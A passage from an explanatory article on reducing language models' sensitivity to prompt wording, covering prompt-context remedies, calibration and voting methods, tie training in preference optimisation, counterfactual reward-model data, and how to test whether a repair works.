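The same approach should work for format, and deleting "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's data ended that habit. For the extraction headings, developers could add reasoning questions that have a "Context:" section and a fully worked answer. Counterexamples are harder to choose for format than for factual claims, such as whether Franklin invented the lightning rod, because somebody has to judge whether each added request deserves a list or a paragraph. The ablations left out the full reinforcement learning stage, which can strengthen or weaken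 a link unpredictably.

### Remedies at the time of use

People who can't retrain a model can still change what comes before the request. Murray and colleagues put example exchanges before the invention questions. These were denials from the training data, normal answers to true attributions, or unrelated exchanges. All three kinds, even the denials, lowered the error rate compared with prompts that had no examples. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model learned its habit from short, isolated questions, and that any preceding text makes the prompt less like those questions.

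Tests on single prompts may therefore overstate how often a link appears in the middle of a conversation. The result also makes corrective instructions harder to test. If a company adds "Do not reject true claims" and the error rate falls, the cause may be the extra text itself rather than its meaning. Testing an irrelevant passage of the same length would control for this.

Anthropic's published system prompts lowered the failure rates in the SURF searches, and the remaining failures were harder to reproduce. The detailed rules in those prompts may have helped, or the model may have benefited simply from having more context.

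The simplest remedy for a user who has noticed the problem is to state the desired format explicitly. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models meet stated requirements much more consistently than unstated ones, though Tülu 3 wrote code for the mergesort request that said "no code". Anthropic advises matching the prompt's style to the desired answer, but this is less direct and can backfire. For example, Tülu 3 might respond with a program to a user who writes in elaborate prose and wants the same in return.

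### Making models less sensitive to wording in general

Other methods try to reduce sensitivity to wording without identifying a cue. Seleznyov and colleagues compared five of them on eight open models and 52 tasks, using ordinary prompts with two solved examples as the baseline. They measured the spread in accuracy across 10 prompt layouts.

| Method | How it works | Result against the baseline |
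|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Corrects for answers the model favours across a batch of questions | Smaller spread on 6 of 8 models, higher accuracy on all 8 |
| Template Ensembles | Averages the answer probabilities over several layouts | Smaller spread on 4 of 8, lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | Penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens change | Lowest average ranking for answer quality |
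| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains on the same content in several layouts | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread on only 1 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency loss | Also penalises different outputs for different layouts | Larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning without the loss |

Batch Calibration did best until the researchers made one answer correct 90% of the time. It then fell behind the baseline in the average ranking, because it implicitly assumes that all answers are about equally common. Fine-tuning worked on new combinations of familiar layout elements, but accuracy fell below the baseline when the training data came from a different dataset.

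The assumption behind Batch Calibration would cause trouble for format too. For each option y, the method computes

score(y) = log P(y | prompt) − average of log P(y) over the batch.

Suppose a model usually gives a list a 10% chance and prose a 90% chance, and this suits most requests. For a request where the list has a 30% chance, the list scores about log(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.1 and prose scores about log(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25. The method would choose the list, even though the model still gives prose more than twice the probability.

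Seleznyov and colleagues tried a majority vote on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, a method that doesn't require access to probabilities. They ran each question in several layouts and took the most common answer. The average spread fell by about 40% in both models, with no loss of accuracy. An application could similarly reword a request several times and return an answer in the most common format. But the rewordings would have to vary the cue, because if they all kept the label "Task:", the vote would preserve the label's effect.

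Training on varied wordings has had mixed results. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on kinds of task absent from the training data. Using several prompt templates per task, but only one in each training batch, raised the smallest Llama model's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. But several multi-template methods lowered the larger Llama model's score on its worst template. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

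They also tested a consistency loss and a *contrastive loss*, which trains a model to represent equivalent prompts similarly. Neither was reliably better than using varied templates alone. In both Llama models, the consistency loss made outputs for different templates more similar on familiar tasks, but not on new tasks.

Unwanted links are hard to weaken partly because different wordings of the same example can push a model's weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found such conflicts in 57% of the trainable parameters. Suppose three wordings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4. The ordinary average is +0.33. Sadrieh's merging methods keep the updates that agree with the majority direction, here +3 and +2, which average +2.5. In models where training could change every weight, merging nearly halved the variation across wordings of the same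 example, with little loss of accuracy.

All three studies used mostly classification or short-answer tasks, so they offer little direct evidence about layout.

### Training on ties

Preference training can also create unwanted links, and collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't remove them. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified model of DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. A superficial feature gains weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it tends to accompany real quality. Both are properties of the data as a whole, so a larger sample only reproduces them more precisely.

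The proposed remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in superficial features, and to pick the "winner" of each at random. Suppose lists win 65% of the original comparisons with prose. If the developer adds an equal number of ties between a list and a prose answer, the figure falls to (65 + 50) / 2 = 57.5%, and the odds in favour of lists fall from 1.9 to 1.4. The tied answers are equally good, so adding them doesn't weaken the model's preference for better answers.

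A tie is more useful when the model strongly prefers one of the two answers. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the rewards that the model implicitly gives the two answers. This is zero when the model is indifferent and close to its maximum when m is 4. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the ties on which a trained model had the strongest preferences.

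One of their experiments on Llama 3.2 1B used emojis, a feature of output style. The safer of two answers was always the better one. It usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test, so a model that had learned to favour emojis would choose badly. For the ties, the researchers paired safe answers with copies that had no emojis. The model chose correctly 68.4% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ties. In a similar experiment on hotel recommendations, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

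The emoji experiment weakened a general preference, not a link to a particular phrasing. To weaken a link between "Task:" and lists, developers would need ties on requests that include the label and work well in either format. If they used ties on how-to requests, they could remove a preference for lists that users share.

Tie training also depends on someone deciding which answers are equally good. A commenter on the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raised this problem, and the reply conceded that ties can't make a model better than the standard used to judge them. If the judges like lists more than they realise, they may call a good paragraph and a slightly worse list equal, and the ties will preserve some of their bias toward lists.

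### Counterfactual answers for reward models

Srivastava and colleagues train more robust reward models on two kinds of answer pairs. For the first kind, a language model identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie, since both are equally useless regardless of length or formatting. These ties work without anyone having to list the superficial features in advance.

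With Gemma 2 9B, this method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, from 81.2% to 87.8%. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 97.9% to 97.5%. The method also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. Leaving out the ties made the results worse, so the improvement did not come only from the rewritten answers.

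Off-topic ties seem well suited to reducing a reward model's tendency to favor lists regardless of the request. The model can still learn from the original comparisons to reward lists on requests where people preferred them, provided that it can tell those requests apart from others. The published accuracy scores don't show whether it can.

### The cost of indifference

Many of these methods reward a model for treating different wordings alike, and users don't always want that. A model that ignored register would answer "yooooooooo" in the same tone as a business enquiry. A developer who judged a repair only by the flip rate would choose a model that answered everything in plain paragraphs, because its format would never change, even though recipes are easier to follow as lists.

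Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, train models to use or ignore a feature on request, rather than always ignore it. They add instructions such as "ignore this keyword" or "focus on this keyword" to training examples and change the correct answer to match. This worked on sentiment, inference and question-answering tasks, including with some features that hadn't appeared in training.

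A developer might tell such a model to ignore headings when choosing a layout but still follow the user's register. The developer would have to know the cue first, though, and would be unlikely to guess one like "elucidate". Once SURF has found a cue, counterexamples in the training data are probably the better choice, because they target one link and don't require an instruction in every conversation.

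### Checking a repair

A good repair removes the effect of the cue and leaves wanted effects alone, so the tester has to measure both. In this invented example, a developer tries two ways to stop the label "Task:" from producing lists:

| Test | Before | Targeted repair | Blunt repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in lists when "Task:" is added | 15 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Increase with an unseen label, "Request:" | 12 points | 3 points | 1 point |
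| Flip rate under a matched paraphrase | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Lists when the user asks for numbered steps | 97% | 97% | 70% |
| Lists in how-to answers minus lists in opinion answers | 70 points | 69 points | 20 points |

The blunt repair looks slightly better on the first two rows because it suppresses lists even when the user asks for them or the task calls for them, as the last two rows show. The paraphrase row helps explain the difference, because a large fall there means the repair made the format more stable in general, not just less dependent on labels.

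The unseen label matters because a model may learn only the exact cases in the repair data. Sadrieh and Štefánik's consistency loss failed in a similar way when the tasks changed. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem by training models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution, always with the same prompt template. It then tested them with an irrelevant opening sentence, with the instructions as a question, and with the parameters in JSON. The improvement persisted with every rewording, but one small Qwen model had an error of 1.10 with JSON, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 with the other versions. Averaging over the rewordings would have partly hidden that weakness.

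A model retrained without 250 suspect examples may differ from the original by chance. As a control, the developer should also train a model without 250 unrelated examples and repeat both runs with different random seeds. Running SURF again afterwards is worthwhile because, if the deleted cue was one of several that predicted the same format, the new model may have learned another of them instead.
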